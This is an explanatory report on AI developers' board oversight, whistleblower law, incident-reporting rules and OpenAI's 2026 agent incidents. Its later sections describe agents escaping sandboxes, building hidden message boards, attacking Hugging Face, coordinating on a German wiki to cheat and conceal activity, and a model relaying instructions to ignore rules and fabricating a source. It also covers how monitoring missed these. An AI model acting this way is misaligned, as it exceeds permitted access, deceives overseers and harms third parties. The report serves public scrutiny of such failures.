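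Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong are likely to avoid doing anything similar. The extent of fear inside OpenAI is unclear because the evidence comes mainly from the three researchers, who are relaying what former colleagues told them. Independent directors could have examined the file in private and told staff whether the company had followed its own rules, but no such review is known.

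On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted a promise that it would not fire whistleblowers. They requested answers by November 13, but whether OpenAI provided them is unconfirmed.

### Resigning in public

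Some employees quit and explain why. Jan Leike, who had co-led the superalignment team, left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had come second to new products. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him shortly before.

Coxon's resignation achieved what an internal memo could not have. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that members of both parties called for new rules, including some who rarely take part in debates about AI. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly called Coxon "correct" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. At least some Anthropic staff evidently feel able to say alarming things publicly under their own names.

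Coxon's departure is weak evidence that Anthropic's internal channels had failed, because he objected to a race between companies, which Anthropic's board could not have ended alone. When an employee resigns publicly, the board loses an informed employee, and the public mostly learns the person's conclusions, since confidentiality agreements still cover much of the evidence.

More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the July petition, which was a less risky way to speak out because a company would find it much harder to fire several hundred people than three. But a text that so many people will sign cannot describe a specific problem with a specific model.

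### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has power over the employee or the authority to investigate.

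The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the late amendments that narrowed it this way. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger may have to rely on older laws, most of which protect only reports of illegal conduct. Federal securities law is even less help to someone who reports to the company first. AIWI notes that, under a Supreme Court ruling, the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform after the 2008 crisis, do not protect people who report only internally.

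The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a security weakness, a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger. It would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. Grassley introduced the act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Grassley tried to pass the act without a recorded vote in late September, but it was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

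The table shows how each law would probably have applied if it had been in force at the time. In the January 2026 case, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her raising child-safety objections to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

| Case | California's SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's wish to criticize OpenAI publicly, 2024 | No | No, though it would protect reports to the government |
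| Aschenbrenner's security memo, 2024 | Only if his job qualified and he feared a catastrophe | Probably; it covers weak security that could lead to theft of AI technology |
| Aschenbrenner's document for outside researchers, 2024 | No | Probably not |
| Safety executive's objections, January 2026 | Probably not; the danger was too small | Perhaps, if the danger was specific enough |
| Two employees' warnings about monitoring, 2026 | Perhaps, if they feared a catastrophe | Probably |
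| Three researchers' internal warnings, 2026 | Perhaps | Perhaps, if they described a specific danger |
| The same researchers' contacts with METR and Greenblatt, 2026 | Probably not | Probably not |
| Coxon's public statements, 2026 | No | No |

Both laws mainly protect what employees tell their company or the government. They mostly don't cover contact with nonprofits and the public, which OpenAI gave as a reason for dismissing people in both 2024 and 2026. The three researchers could still argue that they were really dismissed for their internal warnings. Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. OpenAI would then have to explain its reasons to a court, but only if the warnings qualified as protected reports.

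SB 53 also gives directors a way to learn of concerns without relying on managers to pass them on. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel, update the person who used it every month, and report the disclosures and the company's responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter. AIWI found no mention of the monthly updates or quarterly reports in OpenAI's January policy, though the company may provide them anyway. The quarterly report covers only disclosures made through that channel, so a warning that an employee gives a manager in a meeting does not have to appear in it. If employees are too afraid to use the channel, the report will accurately show no disclosures, even if employees have concerns.

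## What must directors find out, and what must companies report?

Under Delaware's duty of oversight, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, even if they have heard no complaints. Courts rarely hold directors liable for failing to do so. The duty concerns only what reaches the board, and other laws determine what the company must tell regulators, investors and the public.

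### How the duty developed

Delaware's courts once did not require directors to look for wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. Employees of the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers had broken antitrust law, and in 1963 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the directors had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage" to catch them.

The modern duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Directors Monetary Liability for Actions or Omissions Not in Good Faith* (2009), Caremark employees had overbilled and made improper payments for patient referrals, and the company had paid fines and penalties. Stockholders sued the directors for letting this happen. Allen, the judge in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, only had to decide whether to approve a settlement, but he also explained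 what directors owe. They need a system designed to bring them timely and accurate information about the company's performance and its compliance with the law. They don't need to know every detail of the business, and only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable.

Ten years later, Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard. Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, rejected a suit against the directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly for failing to report suspicious transactions. Branch staff had set up accounts for two men who were running a Ponzi scheme, and at least one employee had suspected something illegal. According to the ruling, as Compliance Week quotes it, directors can breach the duty of oversight in two ways:

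- They "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting or control.
- They set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning about problems.

In both cases, the directors must also have known that they were not doing their duty. Even gross negligence falls short of this requirement of bad faith. A director who discusses safety once a year and sincerely believes that this is enough may be a poor director, but probably isn't liable. At AmSouth, a federal agency had found that the bank's program against money laundering "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The directors still won, because the bank had a reporting system and the plaintiffs conceded that no warning signs had reached the board. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* highlights the court's warning against judging directors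 by how things turned out.

Holland also classified a breach of this duty as disloyalty, not carelessness. A company's charter can shield directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so directors may have to pay with their own money for the few claims that succeed.

### An ice cream maker's missing reports

Blue Bell, a Texas company that made only ice cream, had a listeria outbreak in early 2015. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. The ruling in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) allowed a stockholder's suit against the directors to go ahead.

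Blue Bell's managers had plenty of warning. Government inspectors had found condensation dripping into ice cream cartons in 2009 and a spider near the ingredients in 2010. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Two of the 2014 results arrived less than ten days before a January board meeting, but the minutes do not mention them. The directors heard in April that the state's environmental regulator had given the company a good report, and in September that an outside sanitation audit "went well". In February 2015, they met six days after Texas health officials told the company about contaminated samples, and the minutes again record no discussion of listeria. Blue Bell began a limited recall four days after the meeting.

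A lower court had dismissed the suit, reasoning that Blue Bell had safety controls and that the stockholder was complaining about how well they worked. Strine replied that having controls inside a factory does not keep the board informed. According to the complaint, Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no regular time for it at board meetings, and no rule that managers must pass important safety reports to the directors. Following food safety regulations did not make up for this, because a company can satisfy inspectors without telling its directors anything.

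The ruling required the directors to arrange for someone to tell them about listeria, but not to understand it themselves. The selective reporting at Blue Bell also shows why a board should insist on routine reports, because managers who decide what to mention can easily leave out bad news.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software relied on one faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing's stockholders sued, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let their main claim against the directors proceed. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, describe her ruling as one of several in which a Delaware court found that independent directors might be personally liable after a product-safety disaster. At that stage, Zurn had to accept the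 stockholders' well-supported allegations as true, and the case never went to trial.

She asked much the same questions about Boeing as Strine had about Blue Bell:

- **Was a board committee in charge of airplane safety?** None was. The audit committee dealt with risk, but concentrated on financial risk.
- **Did the board discuss safety regularly?** It set aside no regular time to do so. After the first crash, the directors waited more than three weeks to hold a call about it, and attendance was optional.
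- **Did managers have to report safety problems to the board?** No rule required it. The directors received occasional reports, which were mostly favorable or about business strategy.
- **Could employees' safety complaints reach directors?** Boeing had no channel for this, so complaints about rushed production and other dangers stayed with managers.

Zurn found that the allegations could support both kinds of breach. Before the first crash, the board had no system for monitoring safety. The crash was an obvious warning, but the directors treated it largely as a public relations problem and accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe.

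The stockholders also had to show bad faith. Among other arguments, they pointed to the lead director's statements to journalists that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the planes. The company's records showed otherwise. Directors who claim to have done more than they did presumably know what they should have done.

Boeing's directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing because the stockholders had sued on the company's behalf. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. The case probably changed how the company informs its board, but the individual directors suffered little beyond damage to their reputations.

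### The same questions for an AI developer

OpenAI and Anthropic would both do better than Boeing on Zurn's questions, though outsiders can answer only some of them.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Is a board committee in charge of safety? | Yes, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but it belongs to the nonprofit's board | Yes, the safety and risk committee |
| Does the board discuss safety regularly? | Not public | Not public |
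| Must managers report safety problems to directors? | The SSC reviews major releases; no published rule found for incidents | The safety framework provides for reports on models; no published rule found for incidents |
| Can employees' complaints reach directors? | Quarterly summaries under California law; staff may also refer a concern to the SSC | Quarterly summaries under California law |

Neither board has "utterly failed" to set up a system. However, OpenAI's main committee oversees the company from the nonprofit, and the company's own directors have a separate duty to stay informed. The 2025 restructuring agreements require the company to have an Audit & Risk Committee, but Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that it exists. Even a committee responsible for risk may not look at safety, as happened with Boeing's audit committee.

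A suit against either board would more likely claim that directors ignored a warning. The plaintiffs would first have to find out what the directors knew. OpenAI has not revealed whether it told the SSC about earlier failures to contain its agents before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If the committee knew, a court would look at how it responded; if not, the case would depend on whether the directors had arranged to hear about such failures.

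The argument is harder to make against Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft or SpaceX. Strine stressed that Blue Bell could survive only if customers trusted its one product. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost as completely on their models, but a court might not consider AI safety so central to a company that also sells advertising, office software or rocket launches.

Delaware's courts have also been more willing to punish ignorance of lawbreaking than poor judgment about business risk. In 2009, for example, a court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored the bank's exposure to risky mortgages. Safety is heavily regulated in aviation and food, so directors in those industries can hardly claim it was just another business risk. Until recently, few safety laws applied to AI developers. New reporting laws strengthen the duty of oversight, because a director who knowingly lets a company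 ignore them is acting in bad faith. A finding of bad faith could matter more to a director than the fines in those laws, which the company would pay.

In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, a Delaware court ruled that corporate officers also have a duty to watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upward. An AI developer's head of safety who deliberately kept a test result that revealed a danger from the chief executive and the board might breach that duty.

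### Who could sue

Directors of private companies also owe the duty of oversight. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes that Blue Bell, the company in that case, was privately held. OpenAI's directors therefore owed this duty even without a public listing.

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) owe the same duty, and stockholders are still the ones who can enforce it. The 2% minimum stake applies to suits over how directors balanced competing interests. A claim that the board had no information system is arguably not about balancing, and if courts agree, a stockholder with a single share could bring it. A PBC's stated public benefit might also help a plaintiff argue that safety was central to the business, though this is largely untested.

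The stockholder would still have to show that the board could not decide impartially whether to sue. In the Blue Bell case, the plaintiff needed to cast doubt on the impartiality of eight directors and, according to the lower court, had done so for only seven. Strine found reason to doubt an eighth, a retired finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a university building after him. At an AI developer, similar evidence about friendships and shared investments could determine whether a suit can proceed.

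Any damages go to the company and cover only the company's losses. Blue Bell's stockholders had a financial claim because the shutdown forced the company to raise money on terms that diluted their shares. If an AI model hurt thousands of people without costing its developer much, stockholders would have little to recover.

At a nonprofit, the attorney general or a fellow director would usually have to bring the case. The attorney general could act on harm to the mission without showing that the nonprofit had lost money, and can demand documents that a stockholder might never see. But enforcement then depends largely on one public office that has many other charities to supervise. OpenAI's nonprofit could also sue the company's directors on the company's behalf, because it is a stockholder. But the nonprofit's board would have to approve the suit, and most of its members also sit on the company's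 board and could be defendants.

### What companies must report

Reporting laws set firmer deadlines than the duty of oversight does, but each law covers only certain events. The table shows the main rules as of late 2026.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | $1 million per violation |
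| New York's RAISE Act, effective January 1, 2027 | A critical safety incident | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A "serious incident" involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
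| US securities law, for listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | The public, through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Four business days after deciding that it is material | Fines and investor lawsuits, with no single cap |

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

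The public does not see these reports, which California exempts from its public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized yearly summary. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. Not For Private Gain mentions claims that OpenAI violated California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but the people making such claims cannot enforce the law themselves, and only the attorney general can seek fines.

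New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments, finished in 2026, brought most of the act close to California's law and lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million. New York kept a much shorter deadline than California's for incident reports, which developers don't have to file until 2027.

The EU duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models a year later. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, sets more precise deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.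 Meta refused to sign the code but must still follow the act.

The EU also has by far the largest fines. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would earn about $68 billion a year, so a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

Securities law protects investors, so a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A $1 billion accident would cost a company worth $1.1 trillion less than 0.1% of its value, although investors might still care about what it revealed about the company's future. A near miss might not be material even if it alarmed every safety researcher at the company. The four-day rule also covers only incidents that affect the company's own information systems. It does not apply if a developer's agents break into someone else's network without affecting the developer's systems,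 however serious the attack.

Listed companies must disclose specified risks and events in quarterly and annual reports, and their statements must not mislead. They have no general duty to publish every material fact at once. The annual report must also describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risk and how directors are kept informed about it. Stock offerings carry stricter liability. If Anthropic's 2026 prospectus contained a material falsehood or left out something needed to make it accurate, investors could sue the company and its directors without having to prove that anyone intended to deceive them.

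### Harm that falls through the gaps

Suppose agents in a test escape onto the internet and copy another company's private code, causing $20 million in damage but no injuries. Under SB 53, the loss of control is not reportable in itself because it injured nobody, and the damage is far below the billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. The developer would have to report the incident only if the agents had deceived it in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether that happened, and it has an obvious reason to decide that it did not. The EU code suits this case better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is injured.

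Reporting rules are also weak for models that developers use only internally. The EU's AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and their value depends on how carefully the developer looks for risks.

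In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, in addition to its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version". It applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally, while the older framework also covers internal ones. The new document also omits the promise to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of ability. Under the older framework, OpenAI commits to working with third parties, but under the new one it only "may" seek outside input.

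Because SB 53 allows penalties when OpenAI breaks promises in one of its safety documents, OpenAI has reason to include only the promises it is most confident it can keep. A company may reasonably want to avoid a fine for missing an ambitious target, and OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework remains in effect. But if the two documents conflict, an employee or director now has to ask which promises OpenAI considers binding.

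Reporting deadlines also start only when a developer notices an incident, so a developer that is slow to notice gets extra time, and one that never notices never faces a deadline. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. After a similar delay, a developer could report a qualifying incident as late as 22 days after it happened under California's rule, 12 days under the EU code's rule for cybersecurity breaches, and ten days under New York's. A developer with poor monitoring may therefore appear to have a better safety record than one that monitors carefully and reports what it finds. The duty of oversight partly fills this gap, since directors must try to make sure that the company can detect serious problems. But directors breach that duty only if they act in bad faith, so monitoring can be quite weak without a breach.

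None of these rules generally requires the company to tell its board before it tells the authorities. A compliance team could report an incident to California on time while the directors learned about it months later, or not at all.

### Does liability make directors ask more, or write down less?

Lawyers usually tell boards to ask questions and keep a record of the answers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) draws this lesson from *Boeing* and stresses that directors should document their work in a form the company can show to stockholders. The records matter because plaintiffs can ask for them before suing. In the Blue Bell case, plaintiffs relied heavily on what the minutes left out, so a board that discusses safety without recording it may appear never to have discussed it.

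Liability for a prospectus gives directors an even better reason to ask. They can defend themselves by proving that they made a reasonable investigation and had good grounds to believe what the company wrote. The burden of proof for this defense is on the directors, whereas plaintiffs suing over the duty of oversight have to prove that directors acted in bad faith.

But a detailed record can also show that directors received a warning and did nothing. A cautious board might therefore schedule regular safety briefings, ask for short summaries, and send the most worrying questions through lawyers, whose advice courts often keep confidential. That board would satisfy most of Zurn's questions without learning much. Courts do little to discourage this approach because they look harder at whether a reporting system exists than at how well it works.

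A 2025 change in Delaware law may add to the temptation, because it normally limits stockholders who ask for records to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Before the change, Boeing's stockholders obtained a huge collection of internal documents, including emails, which helped them show how the directors reacted to the first crash. Directors now have more reason to keep their doubts out of the minutes and put them in private messages. If they stop keeping minutes, though, a court can order the company to hand over other records that serve the same purpose.

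Liability probably makes boards hold more meetings about safety, but has a weaker effect on how frank those meetings are. There is little direct evidence from AI developers, whose board minutes are private. Directors who want honest reports could ask for the technical team's original findings along with management's summary, and record what they decided to do about them. The record would be evidence against them if they ignored a serious warning, but it would also be their best defense if a reasonable decision turned out badly.

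## What did boards know of the 2026 AI agent incidents, and how soon was the public told?

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No public evidence shows that any director heard about those signs before the attack. The public first learned of the break-in from Hugging Face on July 16, 2026, and learned five days later that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

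### The signs OpenAI noticed

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was training and testing agents in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments that should have kept them off the internet and, in most cases, away from one another. The dates in the table come from the technical report on the incident that OpenAI published on August 26.

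| Date in 2026 | Event | Known response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents begin leaving notes for one another on an internal software service | None |
| May 26 | Agents use the service to reach the internet | A team notices at about this time; what it did next is not public |
| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
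| July 4–5 | The service crashes | Responders find that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume | Staff have rebuilt the service and blocked the flaws they knew about |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | None |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
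| July 19–20 | A security tool flags new activity inside OpenAI | Investigators find the link to Hugging Face, tell the company and start containing the agents |
| July 21 | The public learns of the agents' role | OpenAI publishes an announcement |

The June 27 decision to let the test continue looks worst in hindsight. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call knew that agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network. OpenAI has not explained the decision. The test measured how well models could hack, so some hacking was normal, and the staff may have had no rule for deciding when it had gone too far.

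OpenAI wrote that when the service crashed a week later, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. On-call staff had information about the message board on June 27, but it apparently had not reached their own leaders, let alone a board member, by July 6.

This gap probably affected the decision to resume testing. Someone who knew only that agents had hacked an internal service would have seen a problem with faulty software, which OpenAI dealt with quickly. On July 6, five days before the attack, OpenAI reported a flaw to the outside company that made the software. But someone who also knew about the notes and the internet access would have had reason to worry about what the models had learned, which repairing the service did not change. The agents that built a new message board on July 8 had trained while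 the old one was open. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

OpenAI had other evidence that its models could escape. In a separate July post, it described a model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox to submit its work to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

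OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced, which examines models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders know much less about May and June than about the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked its independent reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only July 7 to 13. The public account of OpenAI's June 27 decision therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

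### A week to discover the attack, a day to announce it

About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on the new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI says the agents were trying to solve their test tasks and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

OpenAI did not realize this until a week after the attack ended. When it wrote to Hugging Face on July 17, it thought it might be one of the victims. The alert on July 19 concerned different activity, inside OpenAI's own systems. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. The two companies then realized they were investigating the same incident.

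After that, OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. It would have struggled to keep quiet because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and gone to the police. OpenAI took longer to stop the model. It began blocking the test on July 20 but did not end all training and use of the research model most responsible until July 25.

### What the Safety and Security Committee knew

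In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". The committee presumably knew about the attack by then. Whether anyone had warned it earlier is unknown.

Going by OpenAI's account, if the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board, they could not have told the SSC about it. Someone on the team that noticed the activity in May could have written to a director, but there is no sign that anyone did. The committee might still have heard that agents had taken over an internal service, or that two employees had reportedly complained to executives about weak monitoring months earlier.

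The SSC's usual review would not have covered the model behind the attack, because the committee reviews major releases and OpenAI said in an August post that this was one of several research models it never intended to release. A dangerous model of this kind might never come before the committee unless managers or directors put it on the agenda.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, they had let the test continue. OpenAI also plans to define which incidents staff must escalate and who can decide to stop a test or notify an affected company. The published plan does not specify when the SSC must be told about an incident, so the committee could learn of an emergency only after managers have dealt with it, when it can only review their decision.

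What directors at Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta knew about their own companies' incidents is also unconfirmed.

### The incident OpenAI chose not to publish

In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, searched the internet for traces of runaway agents. On DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit, they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The agents had used the site as another message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing. About half had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI.

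The activity had begun in May. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries the original Reuters story of September 4, cites two people who said OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks. Four people said some investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also said the German activity did not belong in a report on the Hugging Face attack because the two were unrelated.

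OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* quotes the company admitting that its disclosure practices "need to expand for this new phase of model capabilities". CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI later said it had stayed silent because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported.

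That explanation has some merit. Nobody seems to have lost money or private data, and if a company announced every odd thing its models did, the important cases would be harder to notice. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* also points out that the incident did not fit neatly into the EU code's categories of security breach and serious harm. But a safety committee would want to know that agents had coordinated on a public website to get around their developer's restrictions. The incident is more worrying because it resembles earlier behavior, which suggests a pattern.

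### OpenAI's new disclosure process

On September 16, the company introduced OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By misalignment it means behavior that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case. Senior safety and alignment staff then decide whether to investigate and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

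- OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days.
- It aims to publish cases that need a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- It sets no deadline for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify another organization.

An attack like the one on Hugging Face would go on the last track, which has no deadline, even though such cases matter most to outsiders. Some flexibility is reasonable, because publishing too early could reveal a weakness that the victim hasn't fixed. But OpenAI could have promised to publish a short notice first and leave the details for later, as it did in July.

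OpenAI's process is voluntary, and managers control it. Neither Gulf News nor *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express mentions any role for the board. The process also relies on employees to come forward, and two weeks after introducing it, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for reasons still in dispute.

OpenAI published six reports on the first day. In one, an unreleased model had passed on instructions telling an agent to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal its cheating. The oldest case dated from October 2025, when a model could not find a source, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it. OpenAI cautioned that the six reports were not a full list and did not show how often such incidents happen. Even so, OpenAI published embarrassing cases that nobody outside the company had discovered, which is an improvement on its handling of the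 German wiki.

### How long the incidents stayed private

The table compares the delays. "Unconfirmed" means the date or fact is not established. Google is not included because the dates of any comparable incident there are unconfirmed. The details for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication | Who made it public first |
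|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From May 2026 | Weeks before September 4 | Unconfirmed | September 4 | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| OpenAI: Australian government websites | June 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | By November 16 | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI: uploaded source | October 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | September 16, 2026 | OpenAI |
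| Anthropic: three organizations | From April 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Meta: other organizations' systems | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | By September 2026 | Unconfirmed |

The public may learn of an incident late because the developer was slow to notice it, or because the developer noticed and said nothing. A board would have to fix the first problem with better monitoring and the second with a disclosure rule. Only the Hugging Face case has firm dates for both delays, with seven days to discover the attack and one to announce it. In the German case, OpenAI was slow to notice and then kept quiet until outsiders published.

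Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* found that AI companies had often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all disclosed incidents months after they happened.

### Do the delays depend on the kind of board?

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack eight days after it ended, but took about eleven months to publish the uploaded-source case. Anthropic took more than three months to disclose its earliest breach, so OpenAI's nonprofit compares well with Anthropic's trust in the first case but not in the second. The same nonprofit was responsible for OpenAI throughout, so its legal form cannot explain why OpenAI took about 40 times as long to disclose one case as the other.

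The circumstances of each incident explain more about how soon the public was told. OpenAI published fastest when the victim had already gone public. The Anthropic and Meta incidents may also have been harder to detect. Not For Private Gain notes that those models got into other organizations' systems after someone had accidentally left them outside a sandbox. A model that doesn't have to break out of a sandbox may not set off an alarm.

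Comparing delays can also put honest developers at a disadvantage, because a developer that searches its old records and publishes what it finds will look slow. OpenAI's September reports increased its average delay, although they left the public better informed.

The comparison also rests on too few cases. Only two developers have a mission-based overseer, the dates are incomplete, and nobody can count the incidents companies have kept secret. It supports only the modest conclusion that a nonprofit or trust above the board does not guarantee prompt disclosure, because OpenAI and Anthropic each have one and both published incidents months late.

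### California's lawsuit

On November 16 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, became the first state official to sue over the agents' attacks. He sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. Like many plaintiffs, he makes his factual claims "on information and belief", meaning the state thinks they are true but has not yet proved them.

OpenAI and California Attorney General Bonta agree on much of what happened. OpenAI acknowledges that it switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could really do, that agents escaped, and that it could have responded to some signals earlier. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* goes further, alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, failed to follow its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. "Missed"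 fits the published timeline well, but "ignored" is harder to prove. It might describe the June 27 decision if the staff on call understood what they were seeing.

Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. This does not quite match OpenAI's technical report, in which the company says that its own tool raised the alarm on July 19 and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day. But OpenAI recognized its part in the attack only with Hugging Face's help, so Bonta's criticism of its monitoring still mostly holds.

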